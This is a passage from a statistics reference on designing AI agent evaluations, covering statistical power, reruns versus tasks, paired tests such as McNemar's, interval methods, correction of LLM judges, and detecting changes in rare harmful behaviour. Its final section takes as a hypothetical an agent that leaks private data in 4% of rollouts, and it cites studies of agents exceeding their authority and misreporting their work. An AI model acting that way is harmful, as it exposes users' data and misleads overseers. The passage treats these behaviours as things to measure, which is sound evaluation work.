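If an intervention truly adds 5 points, a single run of 50 tasks has about 9% power to detect it. Power rises to 23% with five rollouts per task, 35% with ten and 78% with unlimited rollouts. Detecting the same effect with 80% power would take about 1,100 tasks at one rollout each, 262 at five or 157 at ten.

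The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, which makes the MDE slightly too small when the researcher estimates the variance from a few tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on editing large files of R code, takes its multipliers from the t distribution instead. Doing the same here would raise the one-rollout MDE from 37 to 39 points for 20 tasks, and by about half a point for 50.

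The assumed variances matter more. If the correlation between the arms were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the MDE would still be 11 points even with unlimited reruns of 50 tasks. Rerun noise may be lower than in the example, because real suites often contain many tasks that an agent nearly always passes or fails. Wang found that a U-shaped distribution of success probabilities fits the data well. For an average pass rate p, this distribution implies a within-task variance of p(1 − p)/2 in each arm.

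As a rule of thumb for teams with no earlier data, the standard error of a paired difference with one rollout per task is about the same as that of one arm's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 points, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 20 points.

A pilot experiment can improve on the rule of thumb, but it estimates ω² imprecisely. In the 50-task example, with two rollouts per task and arm, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.04, more than twice the true value of 0.017. With ten rollouts, the standard error is still about 0.01. A team should therefore calculate the MDE for several plausible values of ω² rather than rely on a single pilot estimate.

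### Claims about these tasks only

The 5-point floor applies to claims about new tasks of the same kind. For a claim about these 50 tasks alone, ω² drops out of the formula. The MDE is then 23 points with one rollout per task and arm, 10 with five, 7 with ten and 2.3 with a hundred, and it keeps falling with more reruns.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second.

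Without the ω² term, only the total number of rollouts matters. Detecting a 5-point effect with the example's within-task variance takes about 1,050 rollouts per arm, whether the team runs 1,050 tasks once each or 50 tasks 21 times each.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* uses this kind of calculation for its recommended numbers of runs. It starts from σ, the standard deviation of the whole suite's pass rate between identical runs. If each arm runs the suite R times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). Setting δ equal to 2.8 of these standard errors gives:

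R = 2 × (2.8σ/δ)²

Detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes nine runs per arm at the median σ of 1.5 points, since 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8. A suite of 50 similar tasks would have ten times the variance and need ten times as many runs before rounding.

| True improvement | Runs per arm, 500 tasks | Runs per arm, 50 similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 354 |
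| 2 points | 9 | 89 |
| 5 points | 2 | 15 |
| 10 points | 1 | 4 |

These figures vary with the agent. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes two runs of the 500 tasks at the lowest σ in the data (0.7 points) and 13 at the highest (1.8 points). The formula treats σ as known, so a team that had to estimate it from its own overall scores would need ten runs instead of nine.

Nine runs of 500 tasks and 89 runs of 50 tasks both come to about 4,500 rollouts per arm, and they detect a 2-point improvement on their own tasks equally well. For new tasks, the 500-task design can detect a smaller improvement. If the effect varies between tasks as much as in the 50-task example, its MDE is 2.6 points, compared with 5.5 for the 50-task design.

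A claim about fixed tasks also requires some reruns. With only one rollout per task and arm, the standard error is right for a claim about new tasks but too large for a claim about the fixed tasks, because it still includes ω².

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, distinguish estimating a score from certifying its precision. If an agent gets the same result on a task every time, one run gives its exact score, but the evaluator can't tell this from that run alone. Cheng and colleagues planned five runs for each of 880 programming tasks and tried to estimate the average of all 4,400 runs from 1,100. They observed one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, then used the disagreements between paired runs to set the width of the confidence interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100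 runs drawn at random from the full set, with a median reduction of 31%.

### Averaging a score and averaging a difference

Published advice on reruns appears to conflict. Messing found them nearly useless on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the score. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls for new questions and, once those ran out, for rewordings of the prompt. Wang recommends averaging over reruns to gain a great deal of power.

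Messing estimated a single score, which depends heavily on how hard the sampled questions are. Most of that variation cancels out in Wang's comparison because both models answered the same questions.

By Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points for significance when each model solves about half the problems. Either averaging over reruns or pairing lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In the 50-task example, unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error of one arm's score from 7.1 points to 4.1, and the standard error of the paired difference from 8.4 to 1.8.

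The tests differed in other ways too. MMLU questions have short answers, so results vary little between reruns, and Messing still had new questions to use the calls on. A team with a fixed agentic suite can't add tasks, and its long rollouts vary a lot between reruns, so Wang's advice suits it better. The exception is when an intervention greatly changes results on a few tasks and doesn't affect the others, because ω² is then large.

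### Dividing a budget between tasks and reruns

If adding tasks takes no extra effort, running each task once is best for a claim about tasks in general. With a fixed number of rollouts per arm, B = nK, the variance of the estimated effect is (ω²K + σ_A² + σ_B²)/B, which grows with K. With 500 rollouts per arm and the example's variances, the MDE is 7.4 points for 500 tasks run once, 8.1 for 100 tasks run five times and 8.9 for 50 tasks run ten times.

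Running fewer tasks more times raises the MDE only slightly here because ω² is small. If the correlation between the arms were 0.5, the MDE would rise from 8.1 points for 500 tasks run once to 13.5 points for 50 tasks run ten times.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared ways of giving coding agents a file of instructions about a software project, and used simulation to estimate what effects a small study could detect. With 17 tasks and three rollouts of each, the simulated test detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Reaching 80% power for a 10-point effect required roughly 120 to 200 tasks. With three rollouts per task and the example's variances, the formula gives about 100 tasks, which broadly agrees with the simulation.

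In Khatri's simulation, going from three rollouts per task to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. This contradicts Khatri's conclusion that variation between tasks dominates and that adding reruns "barely helps", because reruns could not raise power that much if variation between tasks were the main source of noise. By the formula, using the extra rollouts on new tasks would have been only moderately better. With the example's variances, the standard error is 5.4 points for 17 tasks run ten times and 4.7 for 57 tasks run three times.

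In practice, someone has to write each new task. If writing a task costs c and a rollout costs r, a task with K rollouts in each arm costs c + 2rK. The best K minimizes this cost multiplied by the variance of one task's difference, which gives:

K = √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² × c/(2r))

STAGE-Claw's tasks cost up to $40 each to create. At that price, with rollouts at $4 and the example's variances, the best K is √(20 × 5), or 10. A budget of $12,000 then covers 100 tasks and gives an MDE of 6.3 points. Halving or doubling K within the same budget changes the MDE little, since 150 tasks with five rollouts each and 60 tasks with twenty both give 6.6 points. Running 250 tasks once each raises it to 10.5 points. If a task takes $1,000 of an expert's time to write, the best K rises to 50.

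A team using an existing suite can choose only the number of reruns. Miller recommends adding reruns until rerun noise is small compared with ω². In the 50-task example, the two are equal at 20 rollouts per task in each arm, where the MDE is about 7 points. At 50 rollouts the MDE is 6 points, and further rollouts could lower it by at most one more point.

The arms don't need equal numbers of rollouts. If a safeguard makes each rollout four times as expensive, the most efficient design runs the unprotected agent twice as often as the protected one. A team that tests several interventions against one baseline can also run the baseline more often than each intervention, since every comparison uses it.

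For some measures, adding repeats can be worthwhile even when new items take no extra effort to obtain. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses an estimate in which part of the noise falls with the square of the number of repeated calls to a judge. Halving the number of items and doubling the repeats then halves that part of the noise, but using fewer items increases the noise from differences between items, so the best design balances the two. No part of the noise in a pass rate falls with the square of the number of repeats.

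### Giving noisy tasks more reruns

Running every task equally often wastes rollouts on tasks with nearly certain results. For a fixed total, the within-task error is smallest when each task's share of the rollouts is proportional to its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's pass rate. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. A task that an agent passes half the time gets 1.7 times as many rollouts as one it passes 10% of the time.

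The gain from Neyman allocation depends on how much the tasks differ. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it reduces the within-task variance by only 7%. If 40 of 50 tasks always give the same result and the other ten each pass half the time, it reduces that variance by 80%.

Nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so the team must use some of its rollouts to estimate them. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first runs every task a few times. A statistical model then uses the results from all tasks to steady its estimate of how noisy each one is, and allocates the remaining rollouts. Every task gets at least one more rollout, since a task that passed every pilot run may still fail sometimes.

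Shen and colleagues tested the method on 107 combinations of model and question set, with 1,024 recorded answers to every question. Compared with equal reruns, it reduced the variance by an average of 13% at a budget of eight answers per question and 34% at 64. With perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the reduction would have been about 60%. In one combination, the method did slightly worse than equal reruns. The questions covered mathematics, science and short programming problems, so the gains on long agentic tasks could differ.

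A comparison using this method has to average the rollouts within each task first and then average across tasks. Pooling all rollouts would give the noisy tasks more weight and change the quantity being estimated. Each arm also needs its own pilot if the agents differ much. Khatri ran 15 tasks with both Claude Code and Codex, and on six of them exactly one of the two agents had mixed results. Unequal reruns reduce only the within-task variance, so they do not lower the floor for claims about new tasks.

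### Related tasks

The formula treats tasks as unrelated, but many suites contain groups of similar tasks, such as several bugs from one software project. An intervention that helps with one task in a group probably helps with the others, so each extra task in the group adds less information than an unrelated task would.

Take m results from one group, each with variance v and with a correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv, divided by m². This simplifies to:

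(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. It is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance if the m results were unrelated. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and notes that the average group size is a reasonable value for m when groups differ in size.

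Even a weak correlation within large groups of prompts greatly reduces the information they provide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of safety prompts written from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 unrelated ones.

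Measured correlations differ widely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of how coding agents follow their plans and report on their work, found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions in the same code repository. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each diagnostic rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increases the 95% margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

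*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes running agents from 288 starting states in 144 tasks, three times per arm, so each task contributes six rollouts to an arm. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 between rollouts of the same task, the design effect is 2, and the 864 rollouts in each arm are worth about 430 independent ones. The paper estimates an MDE of 8 to 10 points and withdraws an earlier estimate of 4 to 5, which did not follow from its own formula. The new estimate excludes any gain from pairing, which only a pilot can measure.

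These correlations all describe single results, but a comparison depends on the correlation between differences. Rerun noise is independent from task to task, so it lowers that correlation, and averaging over more reruns raises it again. Ignoring related tasks therefore understates the MDE more when a team uses more reruns. Suppose the 50 tasks in the example come from ten projects, five from each, and the intervention's true effects on tasks from the same project have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation raises the MDE from 23.4 to 24.5 points with one rollout per task and arm, from 8.9 to 11.4 with ten, and from 5.1 to 8.9 with unlimited reruns.

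When analyzing the results, the researcher can account for groups of related tasks with a clustered standard error. To calculate it, the researcher takes the difference between the arms on each task and subtracts the average difference. The researcher then adds up these deviations within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n, the number of tasks. The standard error is larger when tasks in the same group deviate in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. The method is unreliable with a small number of groups, such as ten.

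### Stopping before the end of a benchmark

A team may also want to save money by running only part of a suite. To test how large a part is enough, Huang replayed finished public results from SWE-bench Verified, the smaller SWE-bench Lite, τ-bench and AppWorld, in which agents operate everyday apps by writing code. Huang added tasks gradually and, at each stage, used a statistical rule to either declare one of two agents ahead or leave the comparison open.

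Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if the rule contradicted the complete benchmark in at most 5% of cases in either direction and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided. The tasks seen so far also had to include a representative mix of groups, such as code repositories. By this standard, 15% of AppWorld's 585 tasks and 25% of τ-bench's 278 were enough. SWE-bench Verified required 90%, and 95% of SWE-bench Lite was not enough.

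After a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, the rule met its error targets but left 94% of comparisons undecided. Requiring a representative mix of tasks contributed to such delays. When Huang relaxed this requirement by one task per repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough. Requiring a larger lead before counting one agent as better also helped. With a threshold of 5 points, 55% of SWE-bench Lite was enough, and with a threshold of 10 points, 35% was.

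The choice of tasks also mattered. Running the cheapest quarter of τ-bench first used only 11.5% of the full cost, but it never covered the required mix of subjects and reversed several verdicts. On SWE-bench Lite, concentrating on the repositories where the agents' results differed most reduced the share needed, but that calculation used variances from the finished benchmark, which a team running it for the first time would not have.

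The replay holds every outcome fixed, so its percentages don't show whether the complete benchmark identified the better agent. In the 50-task example, when an intervention truly adds 5 points, the intervention arm scores higher in only about two-thirds of complete single runs. In the rest, the arms tie or the worse one leads, and the replay would count a partial run as correct if it reproduced that result.

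## Paired comparisons and tests that hold with few tasks

When both arms attempt the same tasks, a researcher can compare their overall pass rates or average the differences between their pass rates on each task. Both methods give the same estimated effect, but the task-by-task comparison usually has a smaller standard error. Many common significance tests rely on approximations that can fail with a few dozen tasks.

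### What pairing removes

Let A and B be the two arms' pass rates on a task. Across tasks,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the two arms tend to score well on the same tasks. An unpaired analysis treats the arms as separate samples and leaves this term out. A paired analysis includes it, because subtracting B from A on each task cancels the task difficulty they share.

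In the 50-task example, the success probabilities have a variance of 0.083 in each arm and a correlation of 0.9, so their covariance is 0.075. With one rollout per task, each arm's results have a variance of 0.25. The unpaired variance is therefore 0.50, and pairing subtracts 2 × 0.075 to leave 0.35, a reduction of 30%. With ten rollouts per task, each arm's variance falls to 0.10 but the covariance is still 0.075, so pairing reduces the variance by 75%, from 0.20 to 0.05.

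| Rollouts per task and arm | Variance, unpaired | Variance, paired | Reduction | MDE, unpaired | MDE, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 30% | 28.0 points | 23.4 points |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.083 | 64% | 19.1 points | 11.4 points |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 75% | 17.7 points | 8.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0.167 | 0.017 | 90% | 16.2 points | 5.1 points |

Pairing helps less when each arm attempts a task only once, because rerun noise makes it harder to see the difficulty that the arms share. If both arms have a 70% chance of passing a task, one will pass and the other fail in 42% of paired attempts (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With ten rollouts per arm, both pass rates will usually be fairly close to 70%, and the difference between them close to zero.

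Giving matching rollouts in the two arms the same random seed reduces noise in simulations where a small change leaves most later events as they were. It helps less with agents, because their rollouts diverge within a few words, and the same random number then selects a different word in a different sentence. Even if shared seeds gave the arms' outcomes on each task a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of a single run in the 50-task example would fall only from 8.4 to 8.0 points. Sharing the seeds that control the environment is more useful. If a task generates a random customer or database, both arms should get the same one.

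Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain from pairing on real results. Five open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had answered four sets of questions, which gave 40 comparisons. An unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. The middle half of the ratios lay between 1.60 and 2.75, and the full range was 1.33 to 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula already includes the covariance.)

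The ratios closely matched 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two models' results on the same question. By this rule, pairing saves a factor of 1.4 in the 50-task example with one rollout per task and a factor of 4 with ten. Three of Kotawala's four question sets are multiple choice, and the usual scoring method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so rerunning a model changes little. Single agent runs are noisier, so pairing will often help them less.

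Pairing removes only the difficulty that the arms share. Kotawala also compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. One pair differed by 6.6 points, and the lead came mostly from particular subjects. Detecting this gap seemed to require only 432 questions, but accounting for the differences between subjects raised the requirement to 13,621.

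Small effects remain hard to detect even with a few hundred paired questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing which frames of a video to show a model. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in the field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. In 35.8% of the random 200-question subsets Lin drew from a set of 900, the effect was in the opposite direction from the effect on the full set.

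### McNemar's exact test

For one rollout per task and arm, the standard paired test is McNemar's. The agent at the start of this reference passed 25 of 50 tasks with its old prompt and 28 with its new one. Suppose the results for each task were as follows:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 18 | 7 |
| Old prompt fails | 10 | 15 |

The new prompt passed ten tasks that the old one failed, and failed seven that the old one passed.

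The 18 tasks that both arms passed and the 15 that both failed don't help show which prompt is better, so McNemar's test uses only the 17 discordant pairs. If the prompts are equally good, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The probability of ten or more heads in 17 tosses is 0.31. Doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.63, so the gain is well within the range of chance. With 17 discordant pairs, a significant result requires a split of at least 13 to 4, a gain of 18 percentage points.

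With five discordant pairs, even a split of five to none has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. Six to none gives 0.031. Significance therefore requires at least six discordant pairs, and if there are exactly six, all of them must favor the same condition. With more discordant pairs, the lead must still be at least six tasks. A gain below 12 points therefore cannot be significant in a single run of 50 tasks, nor can a gain below 30 points in a single run of 20.

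The exact test is conservative because its p-values change in large steps, and few fall just below 0.05. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value in the worked table to 0.48. It also makes a five-to-none split significant, so the smallest significant gain on 50 tasks becomes 10 points.

The next table shows how often three tests would report an effect when there is none, for comparisons on 50 tasks run once each. The third test is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. In the 50-task example, the arms disagree on 35% of tasks on average.

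| Tasks on which the arms disagree | Exact McNemar | Mid-p McNemar | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

This caution reduces power. For a true effect of 23.4 points, the sample-size formula gives 80% power, but the exact test has about 71% and the mid-p test about 77%. The versions can also disagree on large samples, so a team should choose one before seeing the results. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions that was significant by the approximate version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not by the exact one (p = 0.054).

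### Forty-five scenarios in SudoBench

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) bases its power analysis on the exact test. The suite measures whether an agent acts only on requests it has the authority to carry out. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one fact, such as who wrote a document or what the user may do. The agent passes a scenario only if it carries out the authorized request and refuses the unauthorized one.

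Siu and colleagues ran ten models under four conditions: with no added information, with a label naming each document's source, with a list of permissions, and with both. Each comparison covers one model on one of three groups of 45 scenarios. The table gives the smallest significant lead and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for a given number of discordant scenarios.

| Discordant scenarios | Smallest significant lead | MDE |
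|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | none | none |
| 6 | 6 scenarios (13.3 points) | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 8 (17.8 points) | 18.5 points |
| 20 | 10 (22.2 points) | 26.6 points |
| 30 | 12 (26.7 points) | 33.3 points |
| 45 | 15 (33.3 points) | 42.4 points |

With six discordant scenarios, all six must favour the same arm for the result to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, each must have a 96% chance of favouring the better arm, since 0.96⁶ is about 0.8. The better arm's expected lead is then (0.96 − 0.04) × 6, or about 5.5 scenarios, which is about 12 percentage points in a suite of 45. A team learns the number of discordant scenarios only after running the experiment, so it has to guess this number when planning.

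The suite was large enough to detect the effects Siu and colleagues found. In one group, the list of permissions raised the average pass rate from 4.9% to 51.8%. Since the models started near zero, nearly all the changes were gains, the pattern McNemar's test detects most easily. Of 90 comparisons on this score, 63 were significant. The smallest significant gain was 15.6 points, where eight tasks improved and one worsened (p = 0.039). A larger gain of 17.8 points was not significant because twelve tasks improved and four worsened (p = 0.077).

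Siu and colleagues also argue that when many scenarios are discordant, a small observed difference reflects a small or absent effect, but their own intervals do not support this. With source labels, one model gained eight scenarios and lost seven, a net gain of 2.2 points with a 95% interval from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20.

### Intervals for small suites

Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score, and Anthropic's summary of the paper uses it to calculate the usual 95% confidence interval. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. This method can fail on a small suite. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the agent might fail other tasks.

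Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often different intervals contained the true success probability, which they drew evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage is worse when the true probability is near 0 or 1. For an agent with a 90% chance of passing each of 50 randomly chosen tasks, the normal interval contains the true value 88% of the time.

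For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every success probability compatible with the observed score, using the standard error implied by that probability. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. In the 90% example, it covers the true value 97% of the time. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming that all success probabilities are equally likely, then updating on the results. For 20 out of 20, its lower end is also 84%.

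The normal approximation is riskier for estimating the size of a large effect than for testing for a small one. In their paired simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals covered the true difference too rarely when there were few questions. But they drew the two success probabilities independently, so the arms differed by 33 points on average, far more than most interventions achieve. When they set the two probabilities equal, the normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage.

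*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated a wider range of methods on 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and subsets of real benchmark results. The accompanying software, evalstats, chooses a method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For paired pass/fail results, Arawjo recommends the mid-p McNemar test and the Bonett–Price interval.

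The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary discordant pair in each direction before calculating the difference and its standard error, so b and c discordant pairs out of n tasks become shares of (b + 1)/(n + 2) and (c + 1)/(n + 2). For the worked table, the interval runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 22, almost the same as the normal interval. The two intervals differ more when few tasks are discordant. If both arms give the same result on all 50 tasks, the normal interval has zero width, while the Bonett–Price interval extends about 5 points either side of zero.

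In Arawjo's simulations, this interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method, which deteriorated beyond about 125 items. This is probably because the Bayesian method draws 10,000 candidate values without using the data, and fewer of them fit as the number of items grows. Arawjo ran each paired scenario only 300 times, so each scenario's coverage estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

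Both papers disagree with Miller about how to calculate uncertainty in small suites, but agree that pairing is valuable. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, so their disagreement matters most for small agentic suites. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related tasks, but Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on these were also too narrow in small samples.

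### Several rollouts per task

McNemar's test needs one result per task in each arm. A team with ten rollouts of each task could reduce them to a majority result, but this would hide a rise from 60% to 90% on a task, because both rates would count as a pass.

Matching the rollouts in arbitrary pairs and running McNemar's test on all 500 pairs understates the standard error. This treats ten rollouts of one task as if they came from ten unrelated tasks, although they share whatever effect the intervention has on that task. In the 50-task example, the calculated standard error would be 2.6 points, but the correct one for new tasks is 3.2. If the intervention has no effect on average, the test would be significant in about 10% of experiments instead of 5%. With 50 rollouts per task, the rate would rise to 28%.

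Comparing two pooled totals of 500 rollouts gives the correct standard error of 3.2 points here only because two mistakes cancel. Ignoring the pairing makes the standard error too large, and treating reruns as new tasks makes it too small. If the correlation between the arms were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the false positive rate would be 20%. Siu and colleagues avoid a similar mistake by testing each model separately, since pooling ten models would count every scenario ten times.

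**The paired t-test** avoids the problem by reducing each task to a single number, the difference between the two arms' pass rates. The researcher divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, the result is significant if it exceeds 2.01. The test needs no separate estimate of rerun noise, because the variation between the differences already includes it. It assumes that the tasks are unrelated and that the average difference is roughly normal.

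**The sign-flip permutation test** replaces the second assumption. If the intervention does nothing, each task's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Suppose a team runs eight tasks five times per arm, and the pass rates change by +40, +40, +20, +20, +20, 0, 0 and −20 points, an average gain of 15 points. Six differences are nonzero, so there are 64 combinations of signs. Ten of them give an average at least 15 points from zero, so the p-value is 10/64, or 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the t-test. With one rollout per task, the sign-flip test is identical to McNemar's exact test.

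Both tests can fail when an intervention has a large effect on a few tasks. Suppose a tool raises the success probability by 90 points on a tenth of all tasks and lowers it by 10 points on the rest, so its average effect is zero. In 11% of random 50-task suites, two or fewer tasks benefit. With enough reruns to remove the rerun noise, both tests would show significant harm in those suites, although they should do so in only 2.5% of experiments. Researchers should therefore look at the differences on individual tasks as well as the p-value.

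For a claim about these 50 tasks alone, the researcher can instead shuffle the arm labels among the rollouts within each task. This tests whether the intervention changed anything on those tasks, without accounting for the random variation from choosing them.

**The bootstrap over tasks** estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the suite. The researcher draws 50 tasks with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all of a task's rollouts in both arms together. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of average differences, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Indeed (2026) recommends this method for evaluations with three or five runs per input. The method assumes that the inputs are a random sample from the target population and that runs of the same input are independent.

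The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but a small suite may not contain the rare tasks that would widen the interval. Even with normally distributed differences, a 95% bootstrap interval would cover the true effect about 93% of the time with 20 tasks and 94% with 50. On paired pass/fail data, Arawjo found that no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even with 100 items, and advises against using it with fewer. Kotawala found that the bootstrap's false positive rate was within one percentage point of 5%, but with 500 items.

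**A hierarchical model** describes the tasks and the rollouts together. Bowyer and colleagues use one for groups of related questions. Each group has its own success probability, drawn from a distribution whose centre and spread the model estimates. Repeated rollouts have the same structure, with each task as a group. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, only this model's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size, but they generated the data from the same kind of model, which gave it an advantage.

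To compare two arms, a hierarchical model also needs to let the effect vary from task to task. If it assumes the same effect on every task, its intervals will be too narrow for new tasks, as they are with pooling. A hierarchical model can handle missing rollouts and unequal numbers of reruns, but a few tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies, so the result depends partly on the model's starting assumptions.

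For 50 unrelated tasks with equal numbers of reruns, the paired t-test on task averages is a reasonable default, with the sign-flip test as a check. For graded scores, Arawjo instead recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences rather than their sizes, so it can miss an intervention that helps a lot on a few tasks. evalstats includes intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work.

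### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

None of these tests corrects for errors by a language model judge that scores the rollouts. If the judge favours one arm, a test can correctly find a difference in the judge's scores even when the agents perform equally well. Arawjo simulated this problem and found that strong agreement between the judge and human raters did not prevent it. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

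Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. Human raters score a random sample of the items, and the researcher uses the judge's average error on that sample to correct the judge's scores on all items. In its simplest form, the corrected effect is the judge's average difference between the arms on all items, plus the average amount by which the human raters' difference exceeds the judge's on the sample. The standard error includes the uncertainty in this correction. Arawjo adapted nine common tests in this way, and their false positive rates stayed close to 5% in simulations with biased judges.

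Supplementing human labels with a judge's scores saves little human work on a small suite. It multiplies the effective number of human labels by about 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/n)), where ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores, and m of the n items have human labels. With ρ² = 0.4 and human labels for 15 of 50 tasks, the judge's scores make the 15 labels as informative as about 21 human labels alone. A team with the resources would do better to have people score all 50 tasks.

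## Detecting changes in rare harmful behaviour

A new tool might raise an agent's pass rate from 50% to 70%, but if an agent leaks private data in 4% of its rollouts, even a perfect safeguard can lower that rate by only 4 percentage points. Results vary less when a rate is near zero, but not by enough to make up for the smaller effect.

### What it takes to detect a halving

With independent rollouts and a separate sample in each arm, the sample-size formula becomes:

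n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harmful behaviour without and with the intervention. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196)/0.0004, or about 1,140 rollouts per arm.

| Baseline rate | Rate after halving | Rollouts per arm | Expected harmful rollouts in the baseline arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 | 27 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 | 43 |
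| 4% | 2% | 1,140 | 46 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 |

For rare behaviour, the number of rollouts needed is roughly 47 divided by the baseline rate, so the baseline arm has to produce about 47 harmful rollouts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* estimates that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, has only 23% power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%, even with a one-sided test.

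A small suite can miss the complete elimination of a behaviour. In a single run of 50 unrelated scenarios, McNemar's exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance. An agent that misbehaves at a 4% rate will do so in six or more of the 50 scenarios only 1.4% of the time, so a perfect safeguard would almost never produce a significant result. For 80% power, the baseline rate would have to be about 15%.

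### What zero events show

Suppose an agent misbehaves in none of 50 independent rollouts. If its true rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 rollouts, the bound is 5.8%. A shortcut comes from taking logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", and for 50 rollouts it gives 6%. (The bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 7.1%.)

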